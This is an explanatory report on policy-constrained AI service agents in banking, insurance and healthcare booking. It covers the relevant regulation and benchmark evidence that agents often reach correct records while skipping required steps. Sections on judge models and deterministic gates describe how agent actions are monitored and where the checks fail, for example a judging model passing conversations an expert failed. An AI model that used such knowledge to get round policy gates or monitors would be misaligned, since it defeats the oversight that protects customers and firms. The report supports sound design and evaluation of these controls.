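# Policy-constrained AI agents in banking, insurance and healthcare booking

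## What does a service agent do when it acts on a customer's record?

A service agent is a language model that talks with a customer and calls software tools to act on the customer's behalf. Banks, insurers and clinics have begun to give these agents work that call-center staff used to do, such as disputing a charge, changing an insurance policy or moving an appointment. Each agent works under a policy, which is the firm's set of rules, written in ordinary language, for what the agent may, must and must not do. The policy matters most when the agent can change the firm's records, because the effects of breaking a rule then last beyond the conversation.

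### The loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a customer database on its own. The firm therefore wraps the model in an ordinary program, usually called the runtime, and gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the runtime can run, each with a name and the inputs it needs. When a customer sends a message, the model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions, such as looking up an account. The runtime runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and passes everything back to the model, which again produces a reply or another call. This repeats until the customer gets what they came for or gives up. Phone agents use the same loop, but speech recognition turns the customer's words into text and a synthetic voice speaks the replies.

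Most of what a service agent does is talk to the customer. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents 703 simulated support conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms, which averaged about eleven turns but only a little over three tool calls. The paper, from the contact-center software company Observe.AI, distinguishes tools from tasks. A tool does one small thing, like fetching a customer's record, while a task, like verifying someone's identity, may take several tools in the right order, and policies mostly concern tasks.

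The agent starts with only the customer's opening message, its instructions and the list of tools. It gets all other information by asking the customer or calling a tool. If it has not looked up who owns a transaction, it lacks that information but can still make a confident claim about the owner.

### Reading and writing

Some tool calls only fetch information. Others, called writes, change a stored record. The records discussed here are production records, the live ones that the firm and the customer rely on, not test data.

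*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare, and sorts their tools into five groups. Read tools retrieve records. Check tools test a condition, such as what type of error a customer is reporting. Draft tools prepare a proposed action for the customer to review, and notice tools support the disclosures the customer is owed. Only submit tools carry out the proposed action and change the business record. They are a small minority, accounting for 2 of the 20 banking tools and 1 of the 12 healthcare tools.

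Commercial products also separate answering questions from changing records. *Amazon Connect Health*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a phone agent sold to clinics. One component answers questions about parking, directions and opening hours and changes nothing on the patient's behalf. Another schedules, reschedules and cancels visits. A caller can move from one to the other in a single conversation and may never notice that the agent can now change their record.

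### A dispute over $40

Suppose an ATM pays a customer $60 but the bank debits the account $100, and the customer asks the bank's agent to dispute the missing $40. This case, adapted from a task by Yu and colleagues, shows most of what can go right or wrong when an agent writes to a customer's record.

A careful agent might first read the session data to see whether the customer has logged in, then look up the withdrawal and call a tool that classifies the error. It would then draft a dispute naming the transaction, the merchant, the amount and the reason, and show the draft to the customer. Once the customer agrees, the dispute goes into the bank's system. Only that last step changes the record on which the bank will act. The agent can make a mistake before then, because the case contains three dollar figures (100, 60 and 40) and putting the wrong one in the draft would change the complaint.

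The bank's policy for this case has four rules:

1. The customer has authenticated, meaning they have proved who they are.
2. The disputed transaction is theirs.
3. The customer confirms the exact draft before it goes on file.
4. If the bank requires written confirmation of the complaint, the agent tells the customer so and says where to send it.

Rules 3 and 4 involve different confirmations. Under rule 3, the customer approves the agent's draft in the conversation before filing. The written confirmation in rule 4 is a letter or similar document that the customer sends the bank to support a complaint made orally. Rule 4 comes from Regulation E, the US regulation on electronic fund transfers, whereas rule 3 is a safeguard that Yu and colleagues added and that the regulation does not require. Rule 4 also differs from the other rules in practice, because an agent that forgets to give the notice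 can leave the same dispute on file as an agent that gives it.

When a woman asks her insurer's agent to take her son's car off the family's motor insurance, the agent has to establish that she has authority over the contract, read what it currently covers, show her the changed cover and get her agreement before it changes the record. The order of the steps can matter too. In the insurance tasks of Yu and colleagues, the agent must read a summary of the contract before it checks whether the person reporting has authority to make the report. That sequence comes from an institution's workflow and does not appear in any of the regulations they cite.

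When a patient phones a clinic to move a specialist visit, the agent matches the caller to a health record, applies the clinic's rules on which visits go to which clinicians, checks insurance eligibility, and confirms the new time before changing the calendar. With Amazon's product, the clinic can instead have the agent pass the patient's preferences to staff, who do the booking.

### Why a wrong write differs from a wrong answer

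If the agent gives the ATM customer a wrong answer about, for example, how long disputes take, the error has no effect until somebody acts on it. The customer may doubt it, or call back and hear something else. A wrong change to the customer's record takes effect whether or not anyone believes it. It stays in the record after the conversation ends, and the next program or employee to open the record will normally treat it as true.

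If the bank's agent files the dispute against the wrong withdrawal, the back office starts investigating a transaction that nobody complained about, while the real $40 error goes undisputed. A clerk can fix the record a week later, but the customer has still had to wait that week. The clinic agent's mistake is harder to undo. Once it cancels the wrong visit, the scheduling system can offer the slot to another patient, and if that patient takes it, restoring the old entry will not bring it back. If the insurer's agent removes the wrong car on Monday and the driver has an accident in it on Tuesday, a correction on Wednesday still leaves the driver and the insurer arguing about whether the accident was covered.

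An agent's speed makes its errors harder to contain. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, told Reuters that the new risks of agentic AI come primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*). An agent that misreads a rule can repeat the mistake on every call it takes, at any hour, whereas a clerk would get some cases wrong before a colleague noticed.

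Whether an agent reads or writes is still only a rough guide to danger. Some writes are trivial, such as recording that a patient prefers text messages, and an agent that changes nothing could still kill a patient by falsely reassuring them about chest pain. This is presumably why Amazon's clinic agent sends clinical questions to a person. But for the ordinary business of a bank or an insurer, asking what the agent can change is a good first way to judge the risk.

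### Three places to put a rule

Firms usually put a policy in the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of the conversation and sent to the model with every message. Balaji and colleagues built one of their two test agents this way. They turned a whole operating procedure into a single prompt, wrote its branches as if-then statements, and listed every tool alongside. Such a prompt is quick to write, and a compliance officer can read it. The model usually follows the rules in the prompt, but nothing in the software stops a tool call that breaks them.

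The prompt states rule 2, that the transaction must belong to the customer, as an instruction to dispute only transactions on the authenticated customer's own accounts. Instead, or in addition, a firm can give each proposed call to a second language model, along with the policy and the conversation so far, and ask whether the call complies. It can also put a gate between the agent and the tools. A gate is a program that allows or denies each proposed call under the compiled policy, the part of the written rules that somebody has translated into a form a program can evaluate without a language model. For rule 2, the gate looks up the transaction's owner in the bank's own system and denies the call if the owner isn't the customer who logged in, however persuasive the customer was and whatever the agent wrote about the account.

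A judging model can interpret language, so it can check whether the agent promised the customer that the $40 would come back, which a comparison of account numbers cannot show. But the judge also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade finished conversations and compared its verdicts with a human expert's on 120 of them. The two agreed on 106. Of the 93 conversations that the expert failed, the model passed 10. The team had used these same conversations to tune the judge, so the figures probably overstate its accuracy. A judge that has to rule before each call would also have less of the conversation to go on.

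The gate, by contrast, always returns the same result for the same facts, but it covers only rules that someone has been able to write as conditions on facts it can look up. Yu and colleagues divided their grading in a similar way. Fixed rules check the order of events, the agent's tool permissions, and whether the submitted fields match the confirmed ones, while the language model judges questions of meaning.

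Real systems mix these. The other agent that Balaji and colleagues tested still takes its instructions from a prompt, but only one step at a time. A separate program, the orchestrator, checks the result of each tool call, selects the next step using fixed conditions, and swaps in a new prompt with only the tools for that step. An agent that has not finished verifying identity therefore has no loan-approval tool to call. This does part of a gate's job by limiting which tools the agent can call, but it does not check every detail of the call. Observe.AI runs a system of this design in its clients' contact centers, where it handles more than 6,000 calls a day.

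### How far firms have gone

Clinics have moved furthest, and quickly. At the end of 2025, the research firm KLAS had interviewed more than 3,000 people about healthcare technology. Only 17 of them brought up agentic AI, and only one organization was using it (HIT Consultant, 2025). The count may be low, since a hospital with an automated phone line that books visits might not call it agentic. By contrast, Chief Healthcare Executive reported in February 2026 that 61% of the 100 leaders in a Deloitte survey, half from health systems and half from health plans, said they were building agentic AI initiatives.

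By summer, some of these systems were changing live appointment calendars. PDS Health, which runs more than 1,100 dental and medical practices in the US, let an agent start rescheduling appointments in June 2026, and the agent completed its first live reschedule within days, according to the trade report *PolyAI launches direct Epic integration, PDS Health among 1st to deploy*. (Epic is a widely used system for electronic health records.) Tanner Health's phone assistant changes appointments inside the health system's own tools and then texts the patient the new details, according to CXM's *Hyro Deploys Bilingual Voice AI at Tanner Health to Resolve Patient Calls*. The text gives the patient a chance to catch a mistake. MUSC Health has extended its voice agent from patient calls to its pharmacies, as Pennic (2026) reports in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and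 Specialty Pharmacy*.

In November Amazon moved its appointment agent from preview to general availability, together with agents for prescriptions and password resets. Patients verify their identity once against the health record and can then complete several of these tasks in one call (Pennic, 2026, *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*), so every write during the call depends on that one identity check. The results Amazon advertises offer little evidence about the writes themselves. UC San Diego Health reports saving a minute per call and 630 staff hours a week, but those savings come from verifying patients, which only reads the record.

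Insurers have only partly moved from agents that answer questions to agents that change records. Allstate already has a customer service agent that handles inquiries, and its chief executive expects to add a personal assistant in early 2027 for customers who prefer to have a machine handle their transactions (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). Plymouth Rock went further in August 2026 with a ChatGPT plugin that lets homeowners bind a quote, which puts the cover in force, without speaking to a human salesperson (Recamara, 2026, *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice*). Binding writes to the insurer's records, but it creates a new contract rather than changing an existing one. Customers have also started to send their own agents to collect quotes, and insurers are opening their sales channels to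 these agents with conditions attached (PYMNTS, 2026, *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms*).

Banks have been the most careful with customers' accounts. In December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were preparing trials with retail customers, and Starling described aQplanned tool that would set up standing orders on request, while American banks such as JPMorgan kept their agents in the back office. In June 2026 Fifth Third added a navigational aid to its mobile app. Crosman (2026), in *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*, describes it as helping customers get to what they need in fewer steps. Customers still carry out the actions themselves. The big US banks are stricter still with outside agents. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that such agents may see a customer's accounts but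 may not move money on their own.

That restriction covers outside agents, and a bank may well trust its own agent with more. In November 2026, the FCA observed that financial firms were moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and start to initiate transactions, move money or arrange borrowing.

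## What do the regulators require of a firm whose agent changes records?

Lawmakers have written very little about agents that change customers' records. A firm's duties come mostly from older law on payment errors, insurance, patient data and automated decisions, which usually applies whether a clerk, a web form or an agent makes the change. This law is sometimes hard to apply to agents because its drafters often assumed a person would do the work.

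### The dispute clock in Regulation E

The $40 cash-machine complaint falls under Regulation E. Section 1005.11 lists the errors that a bank must investigate, including when a customer receives the wrong amount of money from an electronic terminal. The customer can give notice orally or in writing, and it must reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows the error. The notice must let the bank identify the customer and the account, explain why the customer believes there was an error and, as far as possible, give the error's type, date and amount.

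Once the bank has notice, a series of deadlines applies.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Bank finishes its investigation | 10 business days after notice |
| Bank takes longer to investigate | 45 days after notice, if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within the first 10 business days |
| Bank tells the customer about the provisional credit | 2 business days after crediting |
| Bank reports the result | 3 business days after finishing |
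| Bank corrects an error it has found | 1 business day after deciding that there was one |
| Customer sends written confirmation, if the bank requires it | 10 business days after oral notice |

The 45 days become 90 for debit-card purchases in shops, transfers that start abroad and new accounts.

A firm with an agent most needs to know when the deadline starts running. The official commentary lets a bank require customers to use a particular phone number or address for complaints, provided it has reasonable procedures for redirecting those who try another route. If the bank puts its agent on that line, the customer gives notice by telling the agent. Suppose a customer does so on Monday, June 1, 2026, at a bank that opens on weekdays. The bank must finish investigating by June 15 or put the $40 back provisionally, in which case it has until July 16. If the dispute only reaches the back office's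 system on Thursday, staff who count from that date will aim for June 18 and miss the deadline by three days, even if every field in the dispute record is correct.

A strict gate can contribute to the same breach. Requiring an amount and the customer's approval of the draft before a dispute is filed protects the record from errors, but a customer who can't remember the amount, or who hangs up before approving anything, may already have given valid notice. The bank needs a way to send that incomplete complaint to a person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, warned in a 2023 report that chatbots may fail to recognize when a customer is invoking a federal right. In that case, the bank's breach is its failure to record the customer's notice.

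If the bank requires written confirmation (rule 4 in the ATM example) and doesn't receive it within ten business days, it may continue investigating without provisionally crediting the $40. An agent that doesn't tell the customer about the letter could therefore leave the customer without the money during a long investigation, and the bank would have a weak claim to the exception. The commentary also bars the bank from waiting for the letter before it starts investigating.

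Banks must keep evidence of their compliance for at least two years. To show that it gave the notice about the letter, a bank has to keep the conversation as well as the dispute record. It could owe more than the $40, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind the regulation, allows triple damages against a bank that withholds a provisional credit and doesn't investigate in good faith.

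### A gap in the American guidance on models

Regulation E governs how a bank handles the complaint, but it has no rules on testing the software that takes it. American banks have long relied on their supervisors' guidance on model risk for that. Model risk is the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or that the bank misuses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the standard guidance in 2011. They asked banks to have models validated by someone independent of the developers, to monitor the models' results and to keep an inventory of the models in use. They also defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which describes a credit-scoring system much better than an agent that files disputes.

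In April 2026 the two agencies, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 text. They left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of the new guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. So a bank can't simply adopt the guidance as its standard for a service agent, although it may borrow the methods. A gate probably wouldn't qualify as a model either, because comparing two account numbers doesn't produce an estimate.

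An agent outside this guidance is still subject to supervision. The same three agencies made clear in their 2023 guidance on third parties that a bank has the same legal duties when it outsources an activity as when it does the work itself. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that American and European bank supervisors were scrutinizing AI agents, along with banks' security and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. But American banks have no settled list of tests to show an examiner.

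### Britain's broad duties

British financial regulation relies more on broad outcomes. The FCA calls its approach principles-based and does not plan extra regulations for AI, so it applies its existing frameworks. The most important for an agent that changes records are the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which the FCA summarises as including giving them the information and support they need. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable for parts of the business, and each must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area.

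The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, applies these duties to agents. Much of it concerns technology companies whose personal agents would act for consumers, but it also covers banks and insurers that use their own agents. Albu reports that a regulated firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy a system has, the risks it creates, and the controls it needs in real time and under stress. This still applies when the firm buys the system from a vendor. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) states in its headline that regulatory responsibility remains with firms.

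*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor may need its own permission once its agent carries out transactions, and that it cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. A product update could therefore change the vendor's legal position, for example if it sells a bank an agent that explains loans and later adds a tool that arranges them.

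The FCA pays particular attention to consent. Firms have to work out how customers authorize a transaction and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). In separate guidance for consumers, the regulator describes two ways of granting authority. Customers can approve each transaction or let an agent operate within limits set in advance. Rule 3 in the ATM example, under which the customer confirms the exact draft, uses the first method. A standing instruction to dispute any duplicate charge under $20 would use the second, and the bank would have much less evidence that the customer wanted any particular dispute.

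*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board that drew on 140 written submissions, explains why this gets harder as agents do more. It ranks uses of AI in five levels by what is left for the human to do. At the fourth level, AI prepares an action and a human authorizes it. At the fifth, AI acts within agreed limits while a human monitors the results. The ATM dispute is at the fourth level for the customer, who approves the draft. It is closer to the fifth for the bank's staff, because none of them sees the dispute before it goes on file.

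Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well up to the third level. Oversight is harder at the fourth, and at the fifth a firm will probably struggle to show that humans have meaningful control, although the manager remains accountable. Under the Consumer Duty, consent and understanding are harder to show at the fourth level, and at the fifth a single consent may not cover an agent that keeps acting.

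It is still unclear what counts as reasonable steps for a manager whose agent makes thousands of small changes, and firms asked Mills for clearer guidance. Mills suggests that better assurance tools, including checks before and after deployment, could help managers meet the standard, and argues that validating a model once often isn't enough for systems that drift or behave unexpectedly. The FCA will decide how to respond to these recommendations. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

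The FCA provided some of that clarification in October, when it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator's support. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove how they meet the regulator's expectations. The FCA has also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

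Examples of good practice are less binding than rules, but a firm that ignores them takes a risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to use supervision and enforcement to address the AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

The customer may use an agent too. A bank's service agent could then be taking instructions from another program that has the customer's login and will confirm any draft it is shown. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognize such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Britain has no legal definition of an agent's identity. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the Mills Review calls for a verifiable identity for each agent, so that a firm can tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority.

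### Insurance

American states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by late 2025. Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written program for governing its AI systems, including those from vendors, with controls that match the harm a system could do to consumers. The insurer should investigate a vendor before relying on it and, where appropriate, obtain contract terms that give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. During an examination, the state can ask for documents on the program, the vendor investigations and the contracts.

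According to the bulletin, decisions that insurers make or support with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the laws on unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling. The bulletin covers how an insurer governs its agent, but has no special procedure for taking a car off a family's motor policy. Insurance law, the contract and the insurer's own procedures determine what the agent must do before it changes the cover.

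Several states have much more specific rules about refusing medical care. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, though software can assist. Texas forbids reviewers of medical care from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review such a denial before the insurer issues it. These laws regulate who decides, so a correct denial can still be illegal. In practice, they restrict the agent's tools. An insurer could let its agent collect documents for a health claim and pass them to a physician, but give it no tool for recording a medical denial.

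An August 2025 opinion from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers the governance of insurers' AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These should include most agents that only service existing policies. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems, and it creates no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to consider fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and robustness in proportion to the risk. The insurer is responsible for the system whether it built or bought it. An ordinary change of address should therefore require fairly light measures, while removing a driver from a policy would justify more.

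### Moving a patient's appointment

The main federal rules on patient data at American clinics come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). An appointment can reveal a patient's illness, so the calendar entry counts as protected health information. HIPAA's Privacy Rule requires the clinic to verify the identity and authority of someone who asks for such information, unless it already knows them, but doesn't prescribe specific questions. A mother who calls about her adult son's visit may prove who she is without having any right to hear about it, so the agent has to verify both her identity and her authority.

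The clinic must also limit access to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The standard has exceptions, including for disclosures to a provider for treatment, but a clinic still has to decide which staff need which categories of information. The sensible equivalent is to give an agent that moves appointments access to the calendar, the contact details and the eligibility check, but not to the doctor's notes. This also limits the damage if someone manipulates the agent, because the agent has no tool to fetch the notes.

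HIPAA's Security Rule comes closest to regulating the write itself. It requires the clinic to:

- give each user of its electronic systems a unique identifier;
- check that a person or system seeking access is who it claims to be;
- protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction;
- record and examine activity in the systems that hold the information.

If an agent works through a receptionist's account, the log will record its changes under the receptionist's name, and investigators won't be able to tell which of them wrongly canceled a visit. The agent should therefore have its own identifier. The integrity requirement is a duty to have suitable policies and procedures, so a single wrong cancellation does not by itself prove that the clinic violated it. A clinic with no way to detect or reverse wrong cancellations would have a weaker case that it complied.

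A vendor that handles patient information for the clinic is normally a "business associate". The two must sign a contract that limits what the vendor does with the data, and the vendor has direct duties under the Security Rule, as does the clinic. The clinic must also keep its written security policies, and records of the actions the rule requires it to document, for six years. It's unclear whether this requirement covers every line of an agent's log, so a clinic has to decide how long to keep transcripts and tool calls. HIPAA doesn't cover the medical rules for booking, so an agent can comply with HIPAA and still book a specialist visit without the referral a clinic requires.

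### European rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across all three sectors in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorizes them or when the person explicitly consents. For the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits.

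Article 22 will rarely matter when an agent files a dispute at the customer's request. Refusals are riskier, because an agent that turns down an insurance claim with no human involved may well be making the kind of decision that the article restricts. A denial by a deterministic gate can also be a solely automated decision, since Article 22 doesn't distinguish between a language model and a fixed rule.

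In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender drew strongly on it. A firm may therefore still be making automated decisions if an employee approves whatever its agent recommends. Britain has since loosened its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept safeguards such as the right to contest a significant decision.

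Another GDPR duty applies whenever an agent changes personal data, whether or not the change involves a significant decision. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and a firm must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay and be able to demonstrate its compliance. If an agent enters the wrong address for a thousand customers, the firm therefore needs a way to find those records, and it would struggle to defend waiting for customers to complain.

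The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use, and most of the agents described here fall outside its high-risk list. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and triaging patients in emergency care. It doesn't include filing a card dispute, changing a motor policy or moving a routine appointment. But an agent's classification can change when the firm gives it another task. A bank's agent that begins by updating addresses would become high-risk if it later evaluated loan applicants.

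In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties include human oversight and logging, and firms that use a high-risk system will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A phone agent with a convincing synthetic voice is the clearest case for an announcement at the start of the call.

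### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

In the best-known case about a service agent's error, the agent gave a customer a wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. A page linked in the reply gave the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

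In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind other courts, and the chatbot had changed no record. But a firm would probably have no better defense if its agent had altered a customer's account.

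American law on electronic contracts is similar. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which predates language models by two decades. It recognizes contracts that a person makes by interacting with an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. The official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

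The same act gives firms a reason to show customers a draft. If a customer makes a mistake with a firm's electronic agent, and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, they may be able to undo the transaction, provided they report the mistake promptly and have not benefited from the result. This is one of the few legal rules that attach a direct consequence to the confirmation step. Suppose a woman tells her insurer's agent to remove the wrong car from her policy. The insurer is in a stronger position if the agent showed her the registration number and the changed cover before it acted.

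Banks might try to shift the cost to customers through their terms and conditions. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies on AI agents, including whether lenders were acting unfairly. In the United States, an agreement cannot waive the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers, so a bank cannot avoid the act's error-resolution process with a clause that makes customers accept whatever its agent does.

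The rules are less clear when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The rule was written with relatives and carers in mind, and it is an open question whether giving a password to a software agent has the same effect. The answer would decide who loses the money when that agent pays the wrong person. Albu reports that the FCA has asked British firms to consider the liabilities they might take on by accepting payment instructions from an AI agent.

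A firm can often recover some of its losses from the vendor that supplied the faulty agent, if the contract allows it, but the customer and the supervisor can still pursue the bank, insurer or clinic. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for instance, banks and insurers remain fully responsible for their legal obligations when they buy technology services.

### Where compiled rules come in

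None of these laws requires a firm to compile its policy into rules that a program enforces. Regulation E sets deadlines and requires notices but doesn't specify the software. HIPAA requires access controls and audit trails, which a clinic could build in many ways. The NAIC and EIOPA ask for governance and controls that match the risk. The FCA wants firms to understand the controls they need in real time, and a gate could help to provide those controls, but the FCA says it aims to give firms flexibility and avoid detailed, prescriptive rules.

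The case for compiled rules is that many legal duties concern the steps leading to a result, so a firm cannot establish compliance by inspecting the final record. An insurer that denies medically unnecessary treatment still breaks California law if no clinician made the decision. A clinic can move the right appointment without having checked the caller's authority to change it. A gate can prevent the agent from changing a record until the required step is complete.

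The gate can also produce some of the records that firms have to keep. A log entry might show which account the agent tried to change, which facts the gate used and why it allowed the call. This can help a senior manager show that they took reasonable steps, or help a bank explain a disputed transfer two years later. But the log proves only that the gate applied the rule as programmed. If somebody coded a 60-day limit as 30 days, the log will show consistent decisions even though the gate wrongly turned away customers who had complained in time, and the firm will be liable for those decisions.

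## How often do agents break a policy that is only in the prompt?

A gate is worth building only if agents break their policies without one. The most detailed evidence for banks, insurers and clinics comes from CXBENCH, the October 2026 benchmark that is the source of the $40 cash-machine dispute. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on its 120 tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields, for 840 runs in all. The agent produced the right final record in 69.3% of runs, but it both did that and followed the required procedure in only 13.8% of all runs.

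### How CXBENCH grades procedure

To grade a conversation, the team first had to decide what the law would require an agent to do in it. They extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merged the duplicates, which left 53. For each one they wrote a rule card, a short record that links a legal provision to evidence in the transcript. In the ATM example, the card for rule 4 links Regulation E to a message that gives the customer the notice about written confirmation. The agent passes if it sends this message before it asks the customer to confirm the draft. The team chose this cut-off so that they would have something definite to check.

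Of the 582 runs that ended with the right record, 466 (80%) were false-passes, meaning the agent broke a required step. In each run, a language model played the customer and was given private facts that the agent could not see. After the conversation, a program compared the final record with the expected one. The procedure was then graded by fixed rules and a judging model, and the agent had to satisfy both.

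| Field | Runs | Right record | Right record and procedure | False-passes among runs with the right record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 140 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Insurance | 140 | 80.7% | 17.9% | 78% |
| Healthcare | 140 | 13.6% | 2.1% | 84% |
| All six fields | 840 | 69.3% | 13.8% | 80% |

The banking figures are the most troubling. A bank that checked only the final records would conclude that its agent was right 94% of the time, but the agent followed the whole procedure in fewer than 6% of runs. The healthcare agents had a more basic problem, producing the right record in only 19 of 140 runs. The 84% is calculated from those 19 runs.

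In one insurance run, the agent filed the right request but went wrong along the way. The customer needed a total-loss review, in which the insurer decides whether a damaged car is worth repairing. The agent read the policy summary, checked the risk of a total loss, drafted the request and gave the required notices. It then corrected the draft, and the customer confirmed the new version before it was filed. But the agent never checked whether the person reporting the loss had the authority to report it. The judging model also flagged that the agent had not carried its notices over to the corrected draft.

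The second objection is reasonable. The 80% figure depends on a strict standard, under which even one minor failed item fails the run. It also depends heavily on the judging model, which was the only check to reject 329 of the 466 false-passes, although a human expert agreed with 83 of the 87 failures it found in a sample. Counting only breaches of the fixed rules, which need no interpretation, leaves 137 false-passes, or 24% of the runs with the right record. These include 47 runs that broke the insurance ordering rule, which is not a legal requirement. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rule cards, so a false-pass does not show that the agent acted illegally.

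The test was easier in one respect than relying on a prompt alone, because the benchmark's software enforced rule 3 of the ATM example. The agents could prepare a draft but not submit it, and the software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the details. Most of the failures involved duties left to the agent, such as giving notices and checking authority.

The seven models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o-mini, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-flash, Qwen3.6-plus and Qwen3.5-plus. GLM-5.1 did best, passing both tests in 21.7% of its runs, followed by GPT-5.4 with 20.8%. Stronger models now exist. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in general capability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

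### Why the final record is not enough

A program that checks only the final database record can't detect a skipped step that wouldn't have changed that record. For example, an agent can skip looking up a customer's membership, or not tell the customer where to send a letter, and still get the same verdict.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a clinic's booking assistant. A patient asks to see a family doctor next Monday, gives a customer number and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Almost all agents skip the look-up that would confirm the membership. The appointment and price are correct if the patient is telling the truth, but a patient who lies gets the same discount.

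The IBM Research team measured how often this kind of omission happens. They used ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code for checking writes, but ran the code only after each conversation had ended. For every write, they noted which look-ups the code needed to check it, then searched the conversation for those look-ups or others that would have given the agent the same information. If the agent had made none of them and the final record was still right, they counted a near-miss.

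The researchers tested six models on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs with at least one write were near-misses. In the most common near-miss, the agent changed a passenger's flight without checking that the new flight was available to book. Some agents relied on the payment method in the original reservation without checking that it was still valid. To test the detection method, one of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the automated search matched every label.

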